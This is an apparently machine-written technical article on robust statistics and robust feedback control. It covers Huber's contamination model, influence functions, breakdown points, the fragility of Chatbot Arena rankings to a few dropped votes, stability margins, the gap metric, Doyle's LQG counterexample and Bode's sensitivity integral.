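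The standard deviation loses precision because its sampling error depends on the average fourth power of the readings, and tripling a reading multiplies its fourth power by 81. When 0.175 percent of the readings come from the wider distribution, the average square rises by only 1.4 percent, but the average fourth power rises by 14 percent.

Looking at the data would hardly reveal the contamination. In a sample of 1,000, fewer than two readings on average come from the wider distribution, and about two thirds of those lie within three standard deviations of the mean, where they look like ordinary readings. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers this Tukey's decisive insight. Statisticians will detect gross departures from normality, so the practical danger comes from those they can barely detect.

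Real data often contain far more errors than this. Hampel's survey cites a check of a clinic's medical data that found 8 to 12 percent gross errors, and a study of earthquake recordings that found 5 percent certain errors and another 2 percent suspected. He concludes that 5 to 10 percent wrong values seem to be the rule. These figures come from the 1960s and early 1970s, when people copied many numbers by hand, so they may not describe modern automatic records.

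### The influence function

Huber's 1964 *contamination model* generalises Tukey's example. The real distribution is

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH,

where F₀ is the assumed distribution, ε is the fraction of contaminated data and H can be any distribution at all. Tukey's H was a wider normal distribution, while the faulty sensor's H was the single value 1000. For a given ε, the model defines an uncertainty set, and all its members lie within a total variation distance of ε from F₀.

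Suppose F₀ is the standard normal distribution, whose centre is 0, and a statistician estimates that centre with either the mean or the median (the middle value of the sorted data). The measure of performance is *bias*, the distance between the estimate and the true centre when there are unlimited data.

Hampel's *influence function*, which measures the slope, is the change in an estimate T per unit of contamination when a tiny fraction t of the data takes the value x:

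IF(x; T, F) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t as t → 0.

Here Δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. For the mean, the contaminated estimate is (1 − t) × 0 + tx = tx, so the influence of x is x. A wrong value of 1000 moves the mean a thousand times as far as a wrong value of 1.

If x is positive, half the data must still lie below the contaminated median m, so (1 − t)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal value is less than m. Near the centre, Φ rises at a rate of 0.399, the height of the bell curve there, so for small t, m ≈ t/(2 × 0.399), or about 1.25t. The influence is therefore 1.25 for every positive x and −1.25 for every negative x. Values of 1 and 1000 have the same effect because the median depends only on whether a value falls above or below it.

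The *gross-error sensitivity* is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median. Loh cites a theorem that no estimator in a broad class has a lower value than the median.

The influence function also measures the loss of precision that comes with this protection. In large samples, an estimate's variance is the average squared influence divided by the number of readings. With clean normal data, the average squared influence is 1 for the mean and 1.253², or 1.57, for the median. The median's efficiency is therefore 1/1.57, or 64 percent, so a median of 100 readings is only about as precise as a mean of 64.

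### Breakdown and worst bias

The counterpart of the margin is the *breakdown point*, the largest fraction of the data that can take arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is 0, because a single wild reading can move it any distance, no matter how many good readings there are. The median tolerates four wild readings out of ten, or 50 out of 101. As the sample grows, the median's breakdown point approaches one half, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when every reading is shifted equally.

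The remaining measure of sensitivity is the worst performance within a stated range of contamination, between a tiny amount and total breakdown. The median's bias is largest when all the contamination lies far out on one side. This worst bias b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. The slope at ε = 0 gives an approximate bias of 1.25ε.

| Contamination | Median's worst bias | Prediction from the slope |
|---|---|---|
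| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | unlimited | 0.63 |

The mean's worst-case bias is unlimited at any contamination above zero. Loh reproduces a textbook rule of thumb that estimating the worst-case bias from its slope at zero contamination is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, half the breakdown point is 25 percent contamination, where this estimate is already too low by more than a quarter.

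Collecting more data does not reduce the bias from contamination. With 10,000 readings, the median's random error is typically about 0.013, but 10 percent contamination can still shift the median by 0.140.

Huber proved that no estimator that shifts along with the data can guarantee an error smaller than b. For any ε below one half, there are two contaminated versions of the standard normal distribution that have the same shape but lie 2b apart. Such an estimator must give answers 2b apart for them. The true centre is 0 in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by b or more.

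Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, also defined a weaker requirement, which concerns the worst case as the range shrinks to nothing. It uses the Prokhorov distance, which stays small when a few values have large errors and all the others have small ones. An estimator is *qualitatively robust* if a small enough change in the distribution of the data, measured by that distance, causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, whatever the sample size. This definition makes precise the vague continuity principle that Huber and Ronchetti criticised. At the normal distribution, the median is qualitatively robust but the mean is not, because a tiny fraction of sufficiently distant values can move the mean anywhere. An estimator either meets the definition or does not, so comparing two that meet it still requires the slope, the worst bias or the breakdown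 point.

### Huber's compromise

The mean is precise with clean data but has no protection against contamination, while the median has the best protection against bias but wastes a third of clean data. Huber's estimator lies between them. It is the value T that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over all readings xᵢ, where

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ k, and k|u| − k²/2 otherwise.

Minimising the sum of squared distances gives the mean, and minimising the sum of absolute distances gives the median. To compute Huber's estimator, a program can start from the median, move every reading more than k away to a distance of exactly k, take the mean, and repeat from that mean until the result stops changing. A distant reading still counts, but no more than one at distance k.

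Huber chose k by treating estimation as a game in which the statistician picks an estimator to keep the variance low and an opponent picks a distribution from the contamination model to make it high. The contamination is symmetric around the true centre, so it causes no bias. The opponent's best choice follows the normal curve in the middle and has heavier, exponential tails beyond k. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this distribution, meaning that it picks the centre under which the data are most probable, and in large samples this gives the lowest possible variance. No other distribution in the model gives Huber's estimator a higher variance, so neither player can improve by changing strategy.

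For 10 percent contamination, Huber's equations give k = 1.14. The table compares the three estimators, with variances multiplied by the number of readings.

| Estimator | Variance with clean data | Worst variance, 10% symmetric contamination | Worst bias, 10% contamination | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |
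| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 | 0.140 | 1.25 | 1/2 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 0.170 | 1.53 | 1/2 |

Huber's estimator has 8 percent more variance than the mean when the data are clean, and its variance is at most 1.49 when a tenth of the data are contaminated. If the contamination lies on one side, the median has a smaller worst-case bias, so the choice between them depends on which errors the statistician expects. With less contamination, the best k is larger (about 1.95 for 1 percent) and the estimator behaves more like the mean.

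Hampel reached the same estimator from the slope. He looked for the estimator with the lowest variance under clean normal data among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen limit. This estimator also limits each reading's effect at a distance k. The two approaches differ in more complicated problems. Ronchetti notes that Huber's game is hard to solve for models without a convenient symmetry, such as the freedom to shift all the data, whereas a derivative is available for many more models.

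Many scientists delete suspicious readings and then take the mean. Hampel thinks this habit explains how statistics managed for so long with fragile methods, and any halfway reasonable rule for rejecting outliers prevents the worst errors. But large errors can hide smaller ones by inflating the standard deviation. In the faulty-sensor data, where it is about 100, another false reading of 200 would lie less than two standard deviations from the mean and pass most tests.

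Some estimates depend on extreme values. A tax office estimating average income, for example, needs the few very large incomes because they contribute much of the total. Hampel accepts that robust methods do not apply when the goal is the expected value of a highly variable population. They suit problems where the answer can be found from most of the data and the rest are mistakes. Statisticians have no formula for deciding which situation applies.

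### From single readings to training examples

A trained machine-learning model is also an estimate from data, since training looks for the parameters that minimise the total loss over all examples. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that influence functions have become a popular way to assign value to training examples, citing a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

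To calculate an example's influence, give each example n a weight wₙ, which is normally 1. Setting it to 0 deletes the example. If the parameters θ exactly minimise the weighted loss, then

∂θ/∂wₙ = −H⁻¹gₙ,

where gₙ is the gradient of the loss on example n, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. An example has a large influence if its own loss changes steeply with the parameters and the total loss is fairly flat in that direction. The formula estimates the effect of deleting any example without training the model again.

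This calculation is much less reliable for large neural networks. The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with a billion parameters it would have 10¹⁸ entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier. If many parameter settings fit the data equally well, H has no inverse and the formula has no unique answer. Retraining without one example may also lead to different parameters because of a different random start, which the derivative ignores.

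Even when all these conditions hold, a derivative describes only small changes. For a simple average, the formula understates the effect of deleting a group of readings by the fraction deleted, so its estimate is 1 percent too low when 1 percent of the data is deleted and 50 percent too low when half is deleted. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, likewise expect the approximation to work best for small subsets and to lose validity when many points are dropped. Huang and colleagues add that it is less accurate for high-leverage points, which have unusual inputs and strongly affect the fit, and they describe a correction that takes slightly more computation.

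### Which data points carry a conclusion

Since the approximation works best for small deletions, researchers can use it to check whether a study's conclusion depends on a few data points. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, define the *maximum influence perturbation* as the largest possible change in a result from removing at most a fraction α of the data. The smallest α that can reverse the conclusion is then its margin of robustness.

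Finding the exact answer is usually impractical. A dataset of 400 points has more than a billion subsets of four, so trying them all would take over 33 years if each analysis took one second. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate the influence of each point, remove the points that push the result hardest in the chosen direction, and rerun the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, this proves it fragile, however roughly the influences approximated the effect of removing the points, but if it survives, some other small subset might still reverse it.

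The studies varied widely in how much data had to be removed to change their conclusions. In a randomised study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, removing less than 1 percent of the data changed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. In a study of small loans in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated average effect on household profit was positive or negative. Other conclusions held when 5 or even 10 percent of the data was removed.

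An estimate can be this fragile even without outliers or a wrong model. Suppose a study measures an effect of 0.02 in 40,000 people, and individual results are exactly normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The standard error is 1/√40,000 = 0.005, so the effect is four standard errors from zero and highly significant. But removing the 400 highest results lowers the average by about 0.027 and makes it negative. With a million people, the effect would be 20 standard errors from zero, and removing the top 1 percent would still reverse it. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the influence of a fixed percentage of the data. Broderick and colleagues trace the problem to a low ratio of signal to noise, here 0.02 to 1.

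A significant result can therefore be sound evidence about the population the researchers sampled but poor evidence about a slightly different one. Broderick and colleagues advise more caution in applying such results to other populations, not discarding them. They point out that policymakers nearly always act on a population that differs from the one in the study.

### Rankings of language models

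Huang and colleagues applied this method to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known platform for these rankings, a user submits a question, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The platform turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one language model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

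In a historical dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are influential because they are very unlikely given the models' scores. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

For each platform with human judges, the table gives the number of votes whose removal changed the leader. It also gives the number whose removal changed the top group when the platform treated models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. The last column shows in how many of 100 trials the leader stayed first after Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the votes.

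| Platform | Votes in total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the top group | Leader unchanged after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) | 100% |

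Confidence intervals usually make the rankings less fragile, but not on Search Arena, where the top group counts as changed if any model joins or leaves it. Replacing the human judges with language models did not consistently help. On Chatbot Arena, nine of the language models' 49,938 votes decided the leader.

One objection to these numbers, similar to the one against the brittleness theorem of Owhadi and colleagues, is that the worst subset depends on the data, and an accident is very unlikely to remove exactly those two votes. The random removals support this objection. Even on Chatbot Arena, deleting about 575 votes at random left the leader in place in most trials, and deleting 0.1 percent of votes left it in place in 97 percent of trials. The worst case matters more if particular users vote carelessly or dishonestly, since their votes are not a random sample.

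I think the Chatbot Arena result is due more to the two GPT-4 versions than to the platform. Their scores were almost equal, so under any method that must put one first, the order will depend on a few votes. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team in a ranking computed the same way.

MT-bench withstood far more removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies and may have been further apart in performance. Separating the two explanations would require the expert judges to compare the two GPT-4 versions.

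## Feedback control with a wrong model of the plant

In feedback control, the *plant* is the machine being controlled, such as an aircraft, a motor or a chemical reactor. Each correction the controller sends to the plant changes the next measurement, so any error in the assumed model affects the result again on every pass round the loop. This differs from averaging, where a bad reading affects the result only once because each reading is used once.

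Errors in the model are also a main reason for using feedback in the first place, as Lehtomaki and colleagues point out. Suppose a motor should turn at speed r and actually turns at speed y. The controller multiplies the difference r − y by C, and the motor turns at P times the command it receives. Then y = PC(r − y), and solving for y gives

y = r × PC/(1 + PC).

If PC = 100, the motor reaches 99.0 percent of the intended speed. If the motor is only half as strong as the engineer assumed, PC is 50 and the motor still reaches 98.0 percent. Without feedback, its speed would halve. For small errors in P, feedback divides the percentage error in the speed by 1 + PC, which is 101 here.

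This calculation assumes that the motor responds instantly. Real plants take time to respond, and a correction that arrives late can push in the wrong direction. Lund University's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) lists making good systems from bad components as a benefit of feedback and possible instability as a drawback.

### Transfer functions and margins

Most control design assumes a linear plant whose equations stay the same over time. If the input to such a plant is a sine wave and the plant is stable, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, but with a different height and a shift in time. The plant's *transfer function* gives both for every frequency. To find it, an engineer takes the plant's differential equation and replaces each time derivative with a multiplication by s. A motor with the equation dy/dt = −y + 100u, where u is the command, has the transfer function

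P(s) = 100/(s + 1).

For a wave of ω radians per second, the engineer sets s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The result is a complex number whose magnitude is the amplification and whose angle, the *phase*, is the shift. At 1 rad/s, this motor amplifies the wave by a factor of 70.7 and delays it by 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle.

The values of s that make the denominator zero are the *poles*. With no input, the plant's output contains a term proportional to e^(st) for each pole s, so the plant is stable if every pole has a negative real part. A feedback loop has its own poles, which are the solutions of 1 + L(s) = 0, where L = PC is the *loop transfer function*. With C = 1, called unit feedback, the motor's loop has a single pole at −101, so it is stable.

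A loop is on the edge of instability when L(jω) = −1 at some frequency. A sine wave at that frequency returns after going round the loop with the same amplitude but inverted. The controller subtracts it, which inverts it again, so the oscillation continues without any input.

Engineers measure the distance to this point in two ways. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before L reaches −1, and the *phase margin* is the extra phase shift the loop tolerates. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) treats both as uncertainty sets. If the true loop is (1 + δ)L, the gain margin covers errors δ that change only the amplification, and the phase margin covers those that change only the phase. Even if both margins are large, the loop can come close to −1 when a small error in amplification and a small error in phase occur together.

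Both margins look excellent for the motor under unit feedback. The phase shift never reaches 180 degrees, so the gain margin is infinite. The amplification falls to 1 at about 100 rad/s, where the phase margin is 91 degrees.

Now suppose the real motor has two small lags of 0.025 seconds each that the model omits:

100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

Without feedback, the two motors respond almost identically to a constant command of 1. Both climb to a speed of 100, with the lagging motor about 0.05 seconds behind. But under unit feedback, only the simple motor is stable. In the lagging motor, the lags bring the phase shift to 180 degrees at 41 rad/s, where the loop still amplifies a sine wave by a factor of 1.19, so the wave grows with each pass around the loop. The lagging motor would be stable only if its gain were below 84 instead of 100.

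The large phase margin was misleading because a degree of phase corresponds to a shorter delay at higher frequencies. At 100 rad/s, 91 degrees is equivalent to a delay of only 0.016 seconds. The motor example also shows that a margin depends on which changes the engineer considers.

### The small-gain condition

To cover errors of every phase, engineers state how large the relative error may be at each frequency. Let P be the assumed plant and let the real plant be

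P(1 + WΔ),

where Δ is any stable system whose magnitude stays below 1 at all frequencies. The weight W sets the size of the error. If |W| is 0.1 at low frequencies and 2 at high ones, the model may be wrong by up to 10 percent for slow movements and 200 percent for fast ones. Engineers call this a *multiplicative* error.

If the controller stabilises the assumed plant, it stabilises every plant in this set exactly when

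|W(jω)T(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency, where T = PC/(1 + PC).

This is the *small-gain condition*. To derive it, imagine increasing the error gradually from zero to its full size. The loop's poles move continuously and start on the stable side, so to become unstable they must cross the imaginary axis, the line s = jω. At the crossing,

1 + L(1 + WΔ) = 0.

Moving LWΔ to the other side gives 1 + L = −LWΔ, and dividing by 1 + L gives

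WTΔ = −1.

But if |WT| is at most 1 and |Δ| is less than 1, the left side has a magnitude below 1, so it cannot equal −1 and the poles never cross. MIT calls this argument the zero exclusion principle.

Conversely, suppose |WT| exceeds 1 at some frequency. Then an error equal to −1/(WT) at that frequency has a magnitude below 1 and satisfies the equation, so the loop oscillates. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, shows how to build such an error using only a constant gain and a time delay. Engineers can then put it into a detailed simulation to see how the loop fails. The margin is 1/max|WT|, the factor by which all the errors could grow before some plant in the set fails.

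NASA's example has the plant 5/(s + 2) and an uncertainty of 10 percent at low frequencies that grows at frequencies above 2 rad/s. A slow controller, which responds to commands up to about 6 rad/s, has a phase margin of 91 degrees. Its largest |WT| is 0.3, so the loop would stay stable with errors up to about 3.3 times as large as expected. A faster controller, which responds up to about 30 rad/s, can't handle all the expected errors, even though its phase margin of 76 degrees also looks safe. Its largest |WT| is 1.42, at 199 rad/s, and an error of 70 percent of the allowed size makes the loop oscillate about 32 times a second.

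At frequencies where feedback works well, L is large and T is close to 1, so the condition roughly means that a controller can act strongly only where the model's relative error is below 100 percent. The simple motor's controller violates the condition at 40 rad/s, where the omitted lags amount to a relative error of 1.12 and |T| is 0.92, giving a product of 1.03.

### When the unstable plant is the closer one

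Because Δ has to be stable, multiplicative errors cannot turn a stable plant into an unstable one. This excludes some errors that feedback handles easily. Consider a runaway motor with the transfer function

100/(s − 1).

After a constant command of 1 for five seconds, the simple motor turns at a speed of 99 and the runaway motor at about 14,700. But under unit feedback the two motors behave almost identically. Their transfer functions from intended to actual speed are 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), so both respond within a few hundredths of a second and settle at 99.0 and 101.0 percent of the intended speed.

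Comparing plants without feedback therefore ranks these two errors in the wrong order. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* computes the H-infinity distance, which for stable plants is the largest difference between two transfer functions at any frequency. The lagging motor, which fails under unit feedback, is at a distance of 4.84 from the simple motor, while the runaway motor, which works under the same feedback, is infinitely far from it.

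*Unstable Systems and Feedback* (Zames and El-Sakkary, 1981) introduced the *gap metric* for this purpose. It compares the graphs of two plants, where a plant's graph is the set of all pairs of input and output signals that satisfy its equations. The gap is small if every pair in one graph is close, relative to the pair's size, to some pair in the other. To hold a speed of 1, the simple motor needs a steady command of 0.01 and the runaway motor needs −0.01. The pairs (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are only 0.02 apart, although the same command sends the two motors to completely different speeds. Zames and El-Sakkary proved that feedback can tolerate an error exactly when it is small in the gap.

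A later variant, the ν-gap (nu-gap), is easier to calculate. If the two plants meet a condition on their poles and phases, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) × √(1 + |P₂|²)),

and otherwise it is 1. Between the simple and the runaway motor it is 200/10,001, or 0.020, at zero frequency. Between the simple and the lagging motor JuliaControl finds 0.888.

A controller also has a margin on this scale, and the controller stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the assumed plant is smaller than that margin. For unit feedback and the simple motor, the margin is 0.71. The runaway motor's ν-gap from the simple motor is well below this value, while the lagging motor's is above it.

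MathWorks, which makes the engineering software Matlab, explains that values close to zero mean any controller that stabilises one plant also stabilises the other. But how close to zero the value must be depends on the controller. With a weak controller, C = 0.005, the margin for the simple motor is only 0.015, which is smaller than 0.020, and the controller fails to stabilise the runaway motor.

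### Several loops at once

An aircraft has separate controls for roll, pitch and yaw, and each affects the others. Under the military flight control specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote, engineers test such systems one path at a time, with all the other gains and phases at their nominal values. But real errors affect several paths at once. For example, a change in altitude or speed changes the air pressure on all the control surfaces.

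NASA's lecture includes a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two loops. If only one gain is wrong, the satellite remains stable however large that gain becomes. Let the two gains instead be 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. The standard equations for this satellite then require, among other things, that

(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) + 100ε₁ε₂ > 0.

If either error is zero, the product ε₁ε₂ is also zero, so testing one loop at a time doesn't reveal the factor of 100. But if one gain is 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low, the left side is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable.

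Changing all the gains together can also miss the problem. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two quantities x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂.

The controller sets u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂, which puts both poles at −2. If the gains change to g₁ and g₂, the poles move to −1 − g₁ and −1 − g₂, so the system stays stable however much either or both gains increase.

But suppose some of the command u₁ leaks into the second channel, so that the plant receives u₂ − 0.08u₁ instead of u₂. The second channel acts on x₁ fifty times as strongly as the first, so the leak acts on x₁ as −4u₁, four times the intended effect of u₁ and in the opposite direction. It moves both poles to zero, so the system is no longer stable. In an aircraft, such a *crossfeed* can come from an unmodelled coupling between two axes.

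For several loops, the condition L = −1 becomes det(I + L) = 0, where L is now a matrix and I is the identity matrix. At zero frequency the example has

I + L = [2, 50; 0, 2],

with rows separated by a semicolon. Its determinant is 4, and it would still be 4 if the 50 were 5 or 5,000. But replacing the 0 with 0.08 makes the determinant 4 − 50 × 0.08 = 0. A determinant that is far from zero can therefore belong to a matrix that is very close to one with determinant zero.

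The *singular values* of a matrix measure this closeness. The largest and smallest are the greatest and least factors by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The smallest is also the size of the smallest change to the matrix that makes its determinant zero, and for the matrix above it is 0.08. Lehtomaki and colleagues calculate it at every frequency and find that, at the worst frequency, the system tolerates crossfeeds only up to about 0.07.

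The smallest singular value often underestimates how much error the system can tolerate, because it allows for every possible matrix of errors. In this example, it guarantees stability only for gains between 0.93 and 1.08, although the true upper limit is infinite. Lehtomaki and colleagues acknowledge that some of the small errors this method detects will never occur in the physical system.

Doyle's *structured singular value*, written μ, lets engineers exclude such errors. They first specify which entries of the error matrix can be nonzero and which must be equal. The reciprocal of μ is then the size of the smallest destabilizing error with that structure. In *Structured Uncertainties*, a post from his lectures on feedback, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) gives an example with a matrix T whose eigenvalues are ½ and whose largest singular value is about 250. If every channel has the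 same gain error, the system tolerates errors smaller than 2. If the error can be any matrix, it tolerates only errors smaller than about 0.004. Other structures give limits in between.

For many structures, software can calculate only upper and lower bounds on μ. Choosing the structure also requires engineers to judge which errors to expect, and Lehtomaki and colleagues think they can learn this only through experience with real applications.

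### Doyle's counterexample

An engineer could look for a design method that always produces good margins instead of testing a finished controller. In the 1970s, designing a *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, seemed to be such a method. An LQR is the controller that minimises a weighted total of squared deviations and squared control effort, assuming a linear model and exact measurements of all its variables. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), an LQR with positive weights tolerates any relative error δ whose real part is at least −0.5. This includes every gain above one half and every phase shift up to 60 degrees. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that, with several inputs, the guarantee holds for each loop only if the weights penalise the inputs separately.

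In practice, sensors are noisy and measure only some variables. Engineers therefore add a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model, compares its predictions with the measurements and corrects its estimates. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, this filter is the best possible estimator, and the combination, called LQG, is the best possible controller. In 1978, John Doyle published a short counterexample showing that LQG has no guaranteed stability margins.

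His plant has two variables, of which the sensor measures only x₁:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v.

Here w is random noise of strength σ that pushes both variables equally, and v is measurement noise of strength 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means accuracy matters more than effort. The model is wrong only about the strength of the actuator, which carries out the command u. The actuator applies mu, but the designer assumes m = 1.

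If the controller knows x₁ and x₂ exactly, the optimal command is

u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The poles of the loop are then the solutions of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0, and the loop is stable if m > 2/f. Since f is greater than 4 for any positive q, every actuator gain of one half or more keeps the loop stable, as the general theory guarantees.

With the Kalman filter, the controller uses estimates of x₁ and x₂ instead. The filter corrects both by the same factor, d = 2 + √(4 + σ), times the difference between the measured and predicted y. The system now has four poles, two from the plant and two from the filter, which solve

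s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df] = 0.

A polynomial like this has all its solutions on the stable side only if every coefficient is positive. Stability therefore requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

For q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10. The constant term is 1 + 100(1 − m), which reaches zero when the actuator is 1 percent too strong. The coefficient of s is 16 + 200(m − 1), which reaches zero when the actuator is 8 percent too weak. Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability, and the full Routh-Hurwitz test shows that the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is about 7 percent too weak. With exact measurements and the same q, the loop would stay stable if the actuator lost less than 80 percent of its strength or gained any amount.

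No choice of the weights q and σ gives margins that an engineer would accept. Since d and f are always greater than 4, df is greater than 16, and the loop fails before the actuator is 6.25 percent too strong. By the condition on the coefficient of s, the loop also fails if the actuator is 12.5 percent too weak. Very large weights reduce the upper margin almost to zero.

The trouble arises because the filter's model treats every difference between prediction and measurement as the result of noise that pushes x₁ and x₂ equally. An actuator error pushes only x₂, so the filter corrects the two states in the wrong proportion. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a repair, which is to design the filter as if strong noise entered the plant at the actuator. The filter then corrects x₂ much more than x₁. The table shows the range of actuator gains for which Doyle's plant remains stable, with q = 60 throughout.

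| Design | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements of both variables | 0.20 | unlimited |
| Filter assumes noise in both variables, σ = 60 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Filter assumes noise in both variables, σ = 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 1.0001 |
| Filter assumes noise at the actuator, σ = 60 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Filter assumes noise at the actuator, σ = 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.62 |
| Filter assumes noise at the actuator, σ = 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 3.14 |

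As the assumed noise at the actuator grows, the margins approach those of the regulator with exact measurements. Performance gets worse, however, because the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise and reacts more strongly to sensor errors. The method also works only for *minimum-phase* plants, which excludes those that first move in the wrong direction after a command.

Lehtomaki and colleagues call Doyle's counterexample extreme. Some LQG controllers have better margins than the corresponding regulator with exact measurements. But Lehtomaki and colleagues also show a published design with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and they warn that such controllers can look reasonable in ordinary plots of their behaviour over time. An engineer therefore has to calculate the margins for each design.

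### Bode's integral

The factor by which feedback reduces the effect of small plant errors is also the factor by which it reduces disturbances such as gusts of wind. Engineers call it the *sensitivity function*,

S = 1/(1 + L).

The sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L) has a small magnitude where the loop gain is large. |S| is the reciprocal of the distance between L and −1, so a high peak in |S| means that the loop is close to instability. S therefore gives both the relative change in the closed-loop transfer function per small relative change in the plant and, through its peak, a kind of stability margin.

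Ideally |S| would be small at every frequency. In 1945 Hendrik Bode published a theorem that makes this impossible for most real systems. As Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, states it, if L and the closed loop are both stable and L falls off at high frequencies like 1/ω², then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, integrated from zero to infinity.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Seiler describes sensitivity as a conserved quantity, which a controller can move from one frequency to another but cannot remove.

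The theorem limits performance in practice because models are unreliable at high frequencies. The small-gain condition therefore requires a low loop gain there, which keeps |S| close to 1, so an engineer cannot spread a tiny amplification over an endless range of high frequencies. Suppose the engineer wants to reduce errors to a tenth up to 10 rad/s and does not trust the model above 30 rad/s. The reduction contributes 10 × ln(0.1) = −23 to the integral. The 20 rad/s in between must contribute +23, so |S| must reach at least 3.2 somewhere in that range. To reduce errors to a hundredth up to 10 rad/s, |S| must reach at least 10, which brings L within 0.1 of −1. Seiler gives 2 as a typical upper limit for |S|. With that limit, even reducing errors to a tenth would require a model that is reliable up to at least 43 rad/s.

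Unstable plants make the trade-off worse because the integral then equals π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L. With one unstable pole at 5, the minimum peak in the first example rises from 3.2 to about 6.9.

Bode's integral also casts doubt on the LQR guarantee, even when the controller has perfect measurements. Lehtomaki and colleagues cite Rudolf Kalman's result that, for a regulator with one input, |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency, so |S| never exceeds 1. Bode's integral rules this out for a loop that reduces errors at any frequency and whose gain falls off like 1/ω². This limit doesn't apply to the regulator's model because its loop gain falls only like 1/ω. But Lehtomaki and colleagues write that the loop gain of a physical system always falls at least as fast as 1/ω². The infinite gain margin is therefore a property of the model, as it was for the simple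 motor, which became unstable with two short lags.

### What robust control offers machine learning

*Robust control* is a branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate stated errors in the model. Matni's *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?* contrasts it with machine learning: machine learning uses data to reduce uncertainty, while robust control uses feedback to mitigate its effects. Machine learning guarantees are usually probabilistic, whereas robust control guarantees cover the worst case. An engineer can combine the two by learning a model from data and designing a controller that tolerates the model's remaining error.

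Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that AI researchers build things, fix bugs as they appear and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, whereas control theorists want advanced mathematics before anyone builds anything. He is satisfied with neither approach. He calls the regulator's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because of Doyle's counterexample. Designing for model errors directly is possible, but it is difficult and universities seldom teach it. He thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulations and pilot programmes.

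Doyle's plant is a counterexample to the expectation that robustness comes with capability, at least if capability means performance on the assumed model. The LQG controller performs as well as possible on that model, but it fails if the actuator is 1 percent too strong. Seiler extends this to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Doyle's problem is a special case of reinforcement learning, and with unlimited data, a program that searches for the best controller converges to the LQG controller, which has poor margins.

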